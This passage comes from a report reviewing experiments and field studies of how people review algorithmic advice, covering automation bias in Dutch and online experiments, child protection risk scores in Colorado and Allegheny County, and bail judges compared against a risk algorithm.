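An agency that plants errors in old files and counts how many its caseworkers find is running a small experiment. Researchers have run larger ones, in which they give people invented cases or cases from past records, vary the advice at random and compare the decisions. Because the advice is assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the advice. Researchers also know which advice is wrong, whereas an agency usually does not.

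Researchers who invent a case can write evidence that contradicts the advice, but those who use historical cases have to rely on recorded outcomes. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen showed participants real US defendants and loan applicants, but could use only defendants whom a court had released and loans that a lender had granted. The experiment avoids the problem of selective labels by excluding everyone the problem affects, including the defendants who worried judges most.

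### Deference to a computer

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked Dutch citizens to imagine sitting on a high school's board. Such boards can include parents and other volunteers, so the task was plausible. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told everyone that the score was 95% accurate. They told a randomly chosen group that an algorithm had produced it and the rest that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to rely on.

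Most participants believed the written evaluation. In the first study, with 605 participants, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' score. In the second, with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. Even with the two samples combined, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about five percentage points or more, so people may still defer somewhat more to computers.

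Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias, by which they mean deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert. This is narrower than following an output despite evidence that it is wrong, which about one in ten participants arguably did, whatever the source of the score. The experiment also can't show who decided well, because if a score really is 95% accurate, keeping the teacher who received a 4 may be a mistake.

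The contrary evidence was also on the same screen as the score, whereas Ana's caseworker would have had to find it on page 22. The experiment tests whether people use contrary evidence in front of them, but not whether they would look for it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, also found little outright deference. They asked 150 people in an online panel to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the last case. Only 25 participants accepted the wrong assessment, but only 58 chose the verdict that the statements supported. The other 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Some would have hesitated anyway, since about a third of those who judged the case before seeing any advice also missed the right verdict. Still, counting only outright acceptances understates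 the influence of wrong advice. A caseworker who must grant or refuse a claim has no middle option, and we cannot tell from the experiment which way the hesitant participants would have gone.

### Advice that matches a bias

To test for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied one teacher's surname in the second study. Some participants saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames. For the others, the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They then repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score. Its last two rows include only participants of Dutch descent.

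| | Citizens, first study | Citizens, second study | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score came from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch name | not compared | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan name | not compared | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher more often when she had a Moroccan name. The result is statistically fragile because it passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It is also weak evidence about algorithms in particular. The Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2% to 12.9% among participants who thought consultants had produced the score, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who thought an algorithm had produced it. The difference between those two increases could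 be due to chance.

The teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score, so the experiment cannot distinguish selective adherence from simple dislike of the name, which would have led a participant to dismiss her whatever her score. To separate the two, the researchers would also have needed a version in which she had a high score.

Civil servants behaved differently from citizens in both tests. They followed an algorithm less often than they followed consultants, and they dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often than the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that this is because trained officials are less prejudiced, since other research has found discrimination among professionals too. They point to the timing of the survey, which took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal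 that involved a discriminatory algorithm. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the rates were closer, at 6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for consultants, and the difference could be chance.

The scandal is a plausible explanation, but the study had no comparison group of people who had not lived through it. Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought proper, because a panel linked to the government had invited them. They saw only the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the most positive written evaluation, which made the score easier to reject. The study therefore doesn't show how an agency's own staff would behave in an ordinary year.

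The Joint Research Centre's experiment, which the EDPS cites against the assumption that reviewers want the right outcome, used professionals as the decision-makers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking were shown 12 pairs of these participants as applicants. They chose one from each pair and earned more if the people they chose had performed well. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had a fair system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a generic system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser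 extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed both systems about equally often, though neither very closely. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. The full paper reports instead that participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system graded that applicant two points above the rival, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, but participants earned no more with either system than without one, so the main problem in this experiment was under-reliance.

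Even so, the advice changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over equally qualified men. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also disadvantaged Italian applicants, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. A slight influence in the same direction on every choice was enough to produce discrimination, without any single reviewer needing to defer much.

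The professionals' own biases also influenced their choices, about equally whether they had the fair system, the generic one or none. Before seeing any applicants, they had stated which types they preferred, and on average Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians. The result counts against the fear that prejudiced reviewers would use a fair system's neutral score as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. It also means that the system's bias and the reviewer's bias roughly add up. A reviewer who prefers men will therefore agree more often with a system that favours men, even if they give its advice no more weight than other reviewers do. An agency that saw only the rates of agreement could easily mistake this for selective adherence.

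Green and Chen reported a related pattern in 2019. Their participants, ordinary US residents from an online work platform, responded to risk scores differently for Black and white defendants, and none of the five ways of presenting the score removed the difference.

### The power to intervene

Everyone in these experiments could depart from the advice, so the results can't show how that freedom affects accuracy. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared participants who could adjust a recommendation with participants who had to submit it unchanged. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how 20 real US high school students had ranked in a national maths test, given nine facts about each. Participants first chose whether to take recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that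 their recommendations for any student differed by at most two percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

Participants who had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the recommendation chose the model about 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. Although their role was to reduce errors, their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the group that could not make changes.

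Participants changed the prefilled recommendation in 63% of cases, so they were not simply rubber-stamping, but they were poor at choosing which recommendations to change. They adjusted 60% of recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. Their changes to the worst recommendations were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others. When they made a change, they altered the model's recommendations slightly less than a person's, although the two sets of recommendations were nearly identical. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as a sign of automation bias.

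This result does not show that people overlook glaring errors, because the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student did far better than others with the same profile, the participants could not have seen this on the screen. They were much like the reviewer in Schoeffer and colleagues' proof, who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. An official who can check payslips is better placed to do so. In a blog post about the study, Sele and Chugunova write that they expect the result to depend on the system's reliability and on the reviewer's expertise and access to the underlying information.

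The gain in uptake brought no benefit in this experiment because the person and the model predicted equally well. In an office where the model predicts much better than the staff, persuading more of them to use it could make up for some bad adjustments. An agency can find out whether it does only by measuring both effects.

Green and Chen compared people who saw a risk score with people who did not. They had 1,156 participants predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again, and 732 predict whether borrowers would default. Each prediction earned 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A prediction of 30% therefore earned 0.91 if the event did not happen and 0.51 if it did. Across all conditions, participants in the court task averaged 0.768, while the risk tool alone averaged 0.803. Almost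 every way of showing the score made people more accurate than they were without it.

However, 32.3% of the defendants in the sample went on to miss court or be arrested. Answering 30% for every defendant would have given an average score of about 0.78, so the participants as a whole did slightly worse than a constant guess. Advice that improves such predictions may help an experienced judge less, because the judge's own predictions start out better, and it may also leave the judge less room to add anything useful.

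### Measures meant to improve review

Green and Chen also tested changes to how people receive advice. One group saw only the risk score. In other groups, participants made their own prediction first, saw an explanation of the score, found the score already filled in as their answer, or learned the true outcome after each case.

Making one's own prediction first gave the best final accuracy in both tasks. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues give weaker support for judging first. In their first experiment, 66.2% of the participants who judged the last case before seeing the wrong advice reached the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the advice and could change their verdict. After that, only 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 participants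 and nine clearer cases, found almost no difference between the groups. Of those who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of the others.

The two findings are compatible. Green and Chen averaged over all cases, and their tool predicted better than their participants, so people who combined its score with their own estimate tended to improve. Agudo and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong, which are the cases agencies employ reviewers to catch. An early judgment seems to help little if the reviewer can quietly abandon it after seeing the system's output. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the official decide first, using the system as a second opinion and sending disagreements to a third party. This would preserve the first judgment but take staff time whenever the official and the system disagreed.

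The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw which features had raised or lowered the score made better predictions than people with no score, but so did people who saw only the score, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanation. In every condition, with or without explanations, participants could not judge how accurate the tool or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the tool more when it was performing well. The Joint Research Centre's screens also broke each grade down by characteristic, so users of the generic system could see that it lowered women's grades because they were women. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair system. But the experiment had no group without these breakdowns, so it can't isolate their effect.

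A confidence display shows the reviewer how certain an output is in a particular case. None of these experiments compared screens with and without one, though some showed similar information. A risk score of 50% already indicates great uncertainty, and Green and Chen's participants saw such scores without learning when to trust the tool. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a wider gap between two grades signalled a stronger recommendation, but even a gap of two points barely changed people's choices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave a different measure, the system's overall accuracy, which they put at 95%. Nearly nine in ten citizens still rejected the score, but everyone saw the same accuracy figure, so its effect is unknown.

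McLaughlin and Spiess varied the advice itself in an online experiment where participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms, some of which could give no recommendation. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, and to influence the decisions they were unsure about. Participants who used it did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm alone. To copy this, an agency would need to know where its staff tend to go wrong, which selective labels often hide.

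Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they seldom hear whether their decisions were right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Green and Chen's result is discouraging, because their participants learned the outcome immediately after each of 40 cases, which few real offices could arrange, and were still no more accurate than people who had never seen the risk score. One defendant's outcome is weak evidence of whether a 30% prediction was sensible, so people may have drawn the wrong lessons from single cases. Summary figures over hundreds of decisions might work better, but that would need to be tested separately.

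Accountability is the least explored of these measures. Several of the experiments paid people for accuracy, but none required them to justify a decision to a superior, a claimant or a court. The nearest evidence is the behaviour of the Dutch civil servants, who may have taken more care because the press and parliament had just exposed a failure. The effect of accountability would depend on which decisions reviewers had to justify. If they must justify only their overrides, as some courts require of judges who depart from a risk score, the easiest response is to override less often. Poland's employment advisers faced that kind of pressure from managers. A duty to justify a random sample of all decisions, including agreements, would not favour either agreeing or overriding. Researchers could compare the two rules quite cheaply.

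### Conditions missing from the laboratory

Participants in these experiments usually have only the information the researcher shows them. A real caseworker may also know that a local employer always pays late, or may telephone the claimant. Such knowledge is the best argument for human review, and experiments that leave it out tend to make reviewers look worse than they are. Other simplifications make reviewers look better than they are, because participants read a few short profiles with the relevant facts in plain view, while officials search long files with more cases waiting.

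The stakes differ too. Green and Chen's participants could earn a bonus of up to two dollars, and they didn't have to justify their predictions to a claimant, manager or newspaper. An official who dismisses a fraud flag may have to explain that decision years later if the claimant turns out to have lied, while a needless investigation rarely damages a career. That would push officials towards accepting adverse outputs in particular, an effect that a bonus for accuracy can't reproduce.

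Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) find that too little is known empirically about the real conditions under which people review automated decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note that existing evidence comes largely from laboratories or from field settings without random assignment.

The experiments are also short. Each participant in the Dutch studies made one decision, and Green and Chen's participants made only 40 predictions each. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they gain experience with a system that performs well. Agudo and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of their participants ever accepted wrong advice. They contrast this with officials in Catalonia, who disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. The comparison is loose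 because the Catalan figure covers all of the tool's ratings, right and wrong, while the experiments counted only responses to wrong advice.

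## Field studies of child protection screening

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected maltreatment a year and cannot investigate them all. Some give their staff a risk score to help them decide which to investigate. These staff are professionals who handle real cases and have their own sources of information, so studies of these agencies cover much of what laboratory experiments leave out.

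### A decision made in minutes

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe how one large Colorado county decides which reports to investigate. A teacher, doctor, police officer or neighbour calls a hotline, and a worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers hears the account read aloud. One member looks up the family's earlier contacts with the agency and the criminal courts while another takes notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. If they decide to investigate, an investigator visits the home and can recommend services or, in extreme cases, removal to foster care. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases, and many of the other families never learn that they were reported.

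Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar process in a large county in the western United States, where teams have no more than 15 minutes on average for each report. They point out that a child whom nobody visits may be seriously hurt or killed, while a needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family. Because a child's death brings publicity and political pressure, agencies have a reason to investigate too much.

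### A score that leaves out the allegation

The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by the predicted chance that the agency will remove them to foster care within two years. In the Colorado county, that chance is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a child who scores 15 and 48% for a child who scores 20. The model uses several hundred facts about the household, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. Its developers left out race, ethnicity and disability. If one child was later removed and another was not, the model ranks the first child higher about 76% of the time.

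The model's score does not reflect the current allegation, because the text of new reports does not reach the state servers that hold the model's data. The score can therefore be low for a child with no history even when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. It can also be high for a child with a long history when the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. The Colorado screen shows the score without recommending a decision, so it is debatable whether a team that declines to investigate a report about a child who scores 19 has overridden anything. An override rate would therefore be of little use here.

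The score predicts whether a child will be removed, which is the agency's own decision. The agency seldom removes a child without investigating first, so past removals partly reflect which families it chose to investigate. Grimon and Mills therefore checked the score against hospital records, which the developers had not used. Children with higher scores later went to hospital more often for the kinds of harm that doctors associate with maltreatment.

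Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the tool after building earlier versions for Douglas County, Colorado, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but the centre supplied the scores and the record of each household's random assignment, and their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

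### The Colorado trial

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool showed scores for about half of newly reported households, chosen at random, and a blank for the rest. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Teams knew about the trial, and managers encouraged but did not require them to look at the score. The main analysis covers 4,681 children. When a score was available, teams wrote it in their notes in 73% of cases, and they may have looked at it in others. Social workers made the decision in both groups, so the trial compares social workers who had the score with those who did not.

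Hospital records reduce the problem of selective labels because they exist whether or not the agency investigated the child. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child's first report, and combined them into a harm index that gives rare and common kinds of visit equal weight. The table shows how the group with the score differed from the group without it. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

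| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance-related visits per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
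| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

All the changes are in the hoped-for direction. Children whom the agency removed to foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations above that of other children, so the average effect is about a ninth of that gap.

The statistical support is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The 21% fall in injury admissions is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the data are compatible with anything from about a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The result for the harm index is only just significant. Grimon and Mills registered the index's six components before the analysis, but not the formula that combines them. Several other formulas gave similar results, but a simple count of visits in any of the six categories fell by 13% with a *p*-value of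 0.100. The fall in extreme harm is the clearest result in the table, but they did not register that test either.

The agency's own records add little evidence. Repeat reports fell by 5%, which could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. Grimon and Mills also left out about a third of the randomised children, for instance because a sibling was already in the trial or a coding error had overwritten the assignment. The remaining children in the two groups had similar recorded characteristics.

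Teams with the score did not investigate more families than teams without it, and children with the same score were about equally likely to be investigated in both groups. Grimon and Mills argue that the teams with the score instead chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence comes from the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk to begin with, and no investigator visited these children after the first report, so if they suffered less harm in the group with the score, its teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in that group, although this result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared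 with 6% in the group without it.

The estimates together imply a large benefit from investigation. If the 70% of children whom nobody visited were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the other 30% must have started out about 0.14 standard deviations more at risk (0.06 × 70/30). For harm to fall by 0.05 across all children, those 30% must have ended up slightly better off than the investigated children in the other group, despite their worse start. Grimon and Mills accept this and treat the trial as evidence that well-aimed investigations protect children. But the calculation combines two imprecise estimates, so the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

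### Effects by group

In the group without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families that received food assistance suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller in the group with the score, but the reductions could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software. Their new calculation starts by treating every change in a gap, from a 200% fall to a 200% rise, as equally likely. On that assumption, the data mostly rule out a widening of the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, but not by race.

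The trial also suggests that the score reduced needless investigations of Black families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the whole sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Across all scores, investigations of Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, but they could easily have missed a real increase in such a small group.

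### What the score would have done alone

No family in the trial had its case decided by the score alone, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. They took the children whose teams had not seen the score, ranked them by it, and assumed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. They then assigned each child a level of harm.

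| Team investigated | Score rule would investigate | Harm under the score rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | As recorded |
| No | No | As recorded |
| Yes | No | As recorded, assuming that the child would have done no worse without a visit |
| No | Yes | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit of investigation, but never below the level for no hospital visits |

The third row favours the score, because the score rule is not penalised for missing a child whom the team had caught. Even so, for any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, average harm was lower among the children whose teams had used the score. One standard deviation is about twice the gap between children in foster care and others, so this range covers most realistic values.

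But the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the score did better than either people alone or the score alone. The comparison with people alone is based on an experiment, but the comparison with the score alone depends on an estimate that could be zero. The method also assumes that every child would gain the same amount from an investigation. If the children whom only the score would have selected would have gained more than others, the score alone would do better than the estimate suggests. The result applies only to this deliberately limited score, and a model that could also read the allegation might do better.

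They then asked whether the agency should at least investigate every child with the highest score, 20. Among uninvestigated children with that score, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score, and only 0.1 above when they did (*p* = 0.070). Compulsory investigation might therefore have caught a good deal of harm before the tool was introduced, but much less once teams could see the score.

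Investigation rates by group are easier to estimate because they depend only on whom the rule would select, not on any assumed benefit. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams carried out without the score. Teams that had the score kept these gaps smaller than following it alone would have.

### Weaker designs in two other counties

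Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, they found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but could not detect effects on children's later outcomes. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the randomisation method made long-term comparison difficult. The researchers switched the score on or off for whole teams a day at a time, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. If half the teams have the score on any given day, a family with three reports has a one in eight chance of never being scored. The two groups therefore become more alike over time, and any difference in later injuries shrinks. Grimon and Mills avoided this by fixing each household's assignment throughout their own trial.

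Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county that introduced its screening tool in December 2021. An unintended software limitation meant the case management system could display the score only in morning sessions, which let them compare decisions made with and without it. They collected about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking a child to a report. They describe the effects as modest: teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, sent more of them to a less intrusive form of assessment and treated high-risk reports much as before.

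These findings need more caution than the number of records suggests. The main estimates use only 6,845 observations. The paper's abstract describes a comparison of mornings and afternoons before and after the tool was introduced, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. Its absence matters because mornings and afternoons differed in other ways. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, and they received somewhat different kinds of report.

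The main estimates also compare cases where teams used the score with cases where they did not. Teams chose when to look, so the comparison mixes the effect of the score with their reasons for consulting it. With every adjustment included, teams that used the score investigated low-risk reports about nine percentage points less often. When Haim and Vaithianathan compare cases by whether the score was available, the reduction is about four points, and the reduction for very-low-risk reports could be due to chance. The shift towards less intrusive assessment appears in a simple comparison of low-risk reports, but not after adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. The results on repeat reports conflict, as the tool is associated with a rate three points lower in one analysis and five points higher in another.

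Haim and Vaithianathan also write that the effects faded, although they give no estimates by period. Teams consulted the score more often over the same months. The effects may have faded because teams had learned from the score and applied those lessons without looking at it, because they kept opening it out of habit but paid it less attention, or because it became less accurate after the pandemic. An agency that monitored only how often staff opened the tool would have seen use rise and probably concluded that the tool was working.

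They suggest that agencies could preserve the tool's influence by investigating every high-scoring report unless the team gives reasons not to. Vaithianathan's centre develops such tools, so she has an interest in whether agencies use them, although the paper openly reports that this one had little effect.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, already has a presumption of this kind. Since August 2016, its call screeners have seen a score that also draws on court, jail and birth records. Each screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it, whereas in Colorado a team discusses the case. If a score is above 17 and a child in the household is 16 or younger, the screen shows a recommendation to investigate instead of the score. The screener then needs the supervisor's explicit approval not to investigate.

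*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared the gap between Black and white families before and after the tool was introduced. The study assumed that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and found no obvious sign of a different trend in earlier years. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county had contracted them to build the tool and that they still work with the county on other projects.

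Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Afterward, the gap fell by 2.0 points, or 19%. Among reports with the same score and similar recorded circumstances, the gap had been 5.9 points and fell by 2.7, or 46%. It fell most at the highest scores, by 8.8 points out of 10.6. This seems to be largely because screeners began to investigate more high-scoring white families. In Colorado, where the screen made no recommendation, teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The contrast suggests that the presumption and the need for approval caused much of the effect in Allegheny County, though the counties also differed in other ways.

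The racial gaps at later stages narrowed too. Investigators did not see the score, so any change in their decisions had to come from a change in which families reached them. For comparison, Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate regardless of the score. Among investigated families, the gap in opening a case for continuing services fell by 5 to 6 points, and the gap in removals within three months fell by about 3. Each gap shrank by at least three-quarters.

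A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. Investigated white families became more likely to have a case opened, which suggests that screeners were finding more of the white families with serious problems. Investigated Black families became less likely to have a child removed, and Rittenhouse and colleagues offer two explanations. Earlier visits may have allowed the county to help families before removal became necessary, which would be a success. Or the score may have sent investigators to low-risk Black families whom screeners would otherwise have left alone, which would be a harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues cannot determine from the data which explanation is right, so they do not claim that families were better off.

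In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared the same county's decisions with those the score alone would have produced, and credited the workers with reducing the disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the score to decide alone. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. With invented numbers, people alone might investigate Black families 11 points more often, the score alone 15 points and people with the score 9 points. Using both would then reduce the disparity by 2 points compared with people alone and by 6 points compared with the score alone. A county deciding whether to adopt a score needs the comparison with people alone, while a county deciding whether to remove its screeners needs the comparison with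 the score alone.

### Why people may have added value

The most obvious explanation is that teams knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. This could well explain why people with the score seem to do at least as well as the score alone, and it would fit Green's example of the Allegheny County staff who overrode many of their tool's errors. But it cannot by itself explain why the Colorado teams did better with the score than without it, because the teams heard the allegation in both cases.

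The score must therefore have changed how the teams used what they knew. Grimon and Mills suggest that it summarised the family's history and left the team free to think about what was new. The share of cases whose discussion notes contained words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", was 4.3 percentage points higher when the score was available (*p* = 0.039). The share mentioning siblings or custody was 4.1 points higher (*p* = 0.059). These differences are small, and Grimon and Mills chose the groups of words themselves. The tool also listed a score for every child in the household, which might alone have led note-takers to mention siblings. The length of discussions did not change significantly, so if the score saved the teams effort, they used it on other parts of the same case.

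The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, as this explanation predicts. Harm decreased when the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital, and it hardly changed in other cases. However, children in these difficult cases also suffered more harm to begin with, so good decisions could prevent more of it.

A simpler possibility is that opening the tool reminded teams to consider the family's past. The trial partly rules this out, because teams in both groups opened the tool and were supposed to write down either the score or "No Score". For 11% of the children in the group with the score, the team tried to see it but could not, and these children fared much like those in the group without the score. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any number on the screen might still have drawn attention to the family's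 history.

There is less evidence on team discussion. Colleagues can question one another's reading of a score, and Haim and Vaithianathan expect discussion to limit automation bias. But the Colorado teams deliberated in both groups, so the trial could not compare team discussion with deciding alone. The estimated reduction in harm was somewhat larger in bigger teams, but the difference could be due to chance, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. Some racial and social gaps in harm also narrowed more in bigger teams. In Allegheny County, gaps in investigation narrowed without any team discussion, so discussion does not seem necessary for that result.

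The teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also knew the allegation and decided together, yet the score changed their decisions little. This does not necessarily count against either explanation, because Haim and Vaithianathan measured decisions and not children's health. Investigation rates by score alone would also have shown almost no effect in the Colorado trial, because the improvement there came from choosing differently among children with similar scores.

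Grimon and Mills also suggest that teams considered both how much danger the child was in and whether an investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might add little for them. A child with a score of 8 whose mother has a violent new partner might gain much more. This would explain why harm fell even though teams did not send investigators to more high-scoring children. But the direct evidence, from the children whom nobody visited, shows only that teams became better at judging danger. To find out whether they also judged the benefit well, an agency would have to assign investigations at random among borderline reports and compare the children's later health.

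## Field studies of judges and admissions readers

A US bail judge decides, usually alone and within minutes, whether a person under arrest can go home before trial. Many judges see a risk score and a recommendation first. They can reject both. Court records show when they do, and later whether the defendants they released returned to court or were arrested again. To learn whether its own staff override recommendations well, an agency would need similar records.

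Courts differ from agencies in ways that limit the comparison. No manager can tell a judge how to rule, whereas a caseworker has targets, guidance and a supervisor. Many American judges also have to win elections. Bail law can set an unusually narrow aim, which is to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. A good prediction then settles much of the decision, whereas a claim like Ana's does not depend on a prediction.

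### Measuring judges against the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

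A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her ability to predict, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient but ranks defendants as the algorithm does would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

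Selective labels get in the way, because some of that lowest-scoring 80% were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. Differences between judges supply the missing figure. Among defendants arrested at the same time, the court's rota assigns judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. The method then has four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them, and others release far fewer.
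2. Plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, and draw a line through the points. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives the misconduct to expect if everyone in the group went free.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. Compare each judge's actual rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, allowing for chance.

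For the 84.5% of defendants whom the algorithm would release, for example, step 2 gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and saw 16% of them commit misconduct would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

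With it, Angelova and colleagues put the share at 90%. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same share in the version since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

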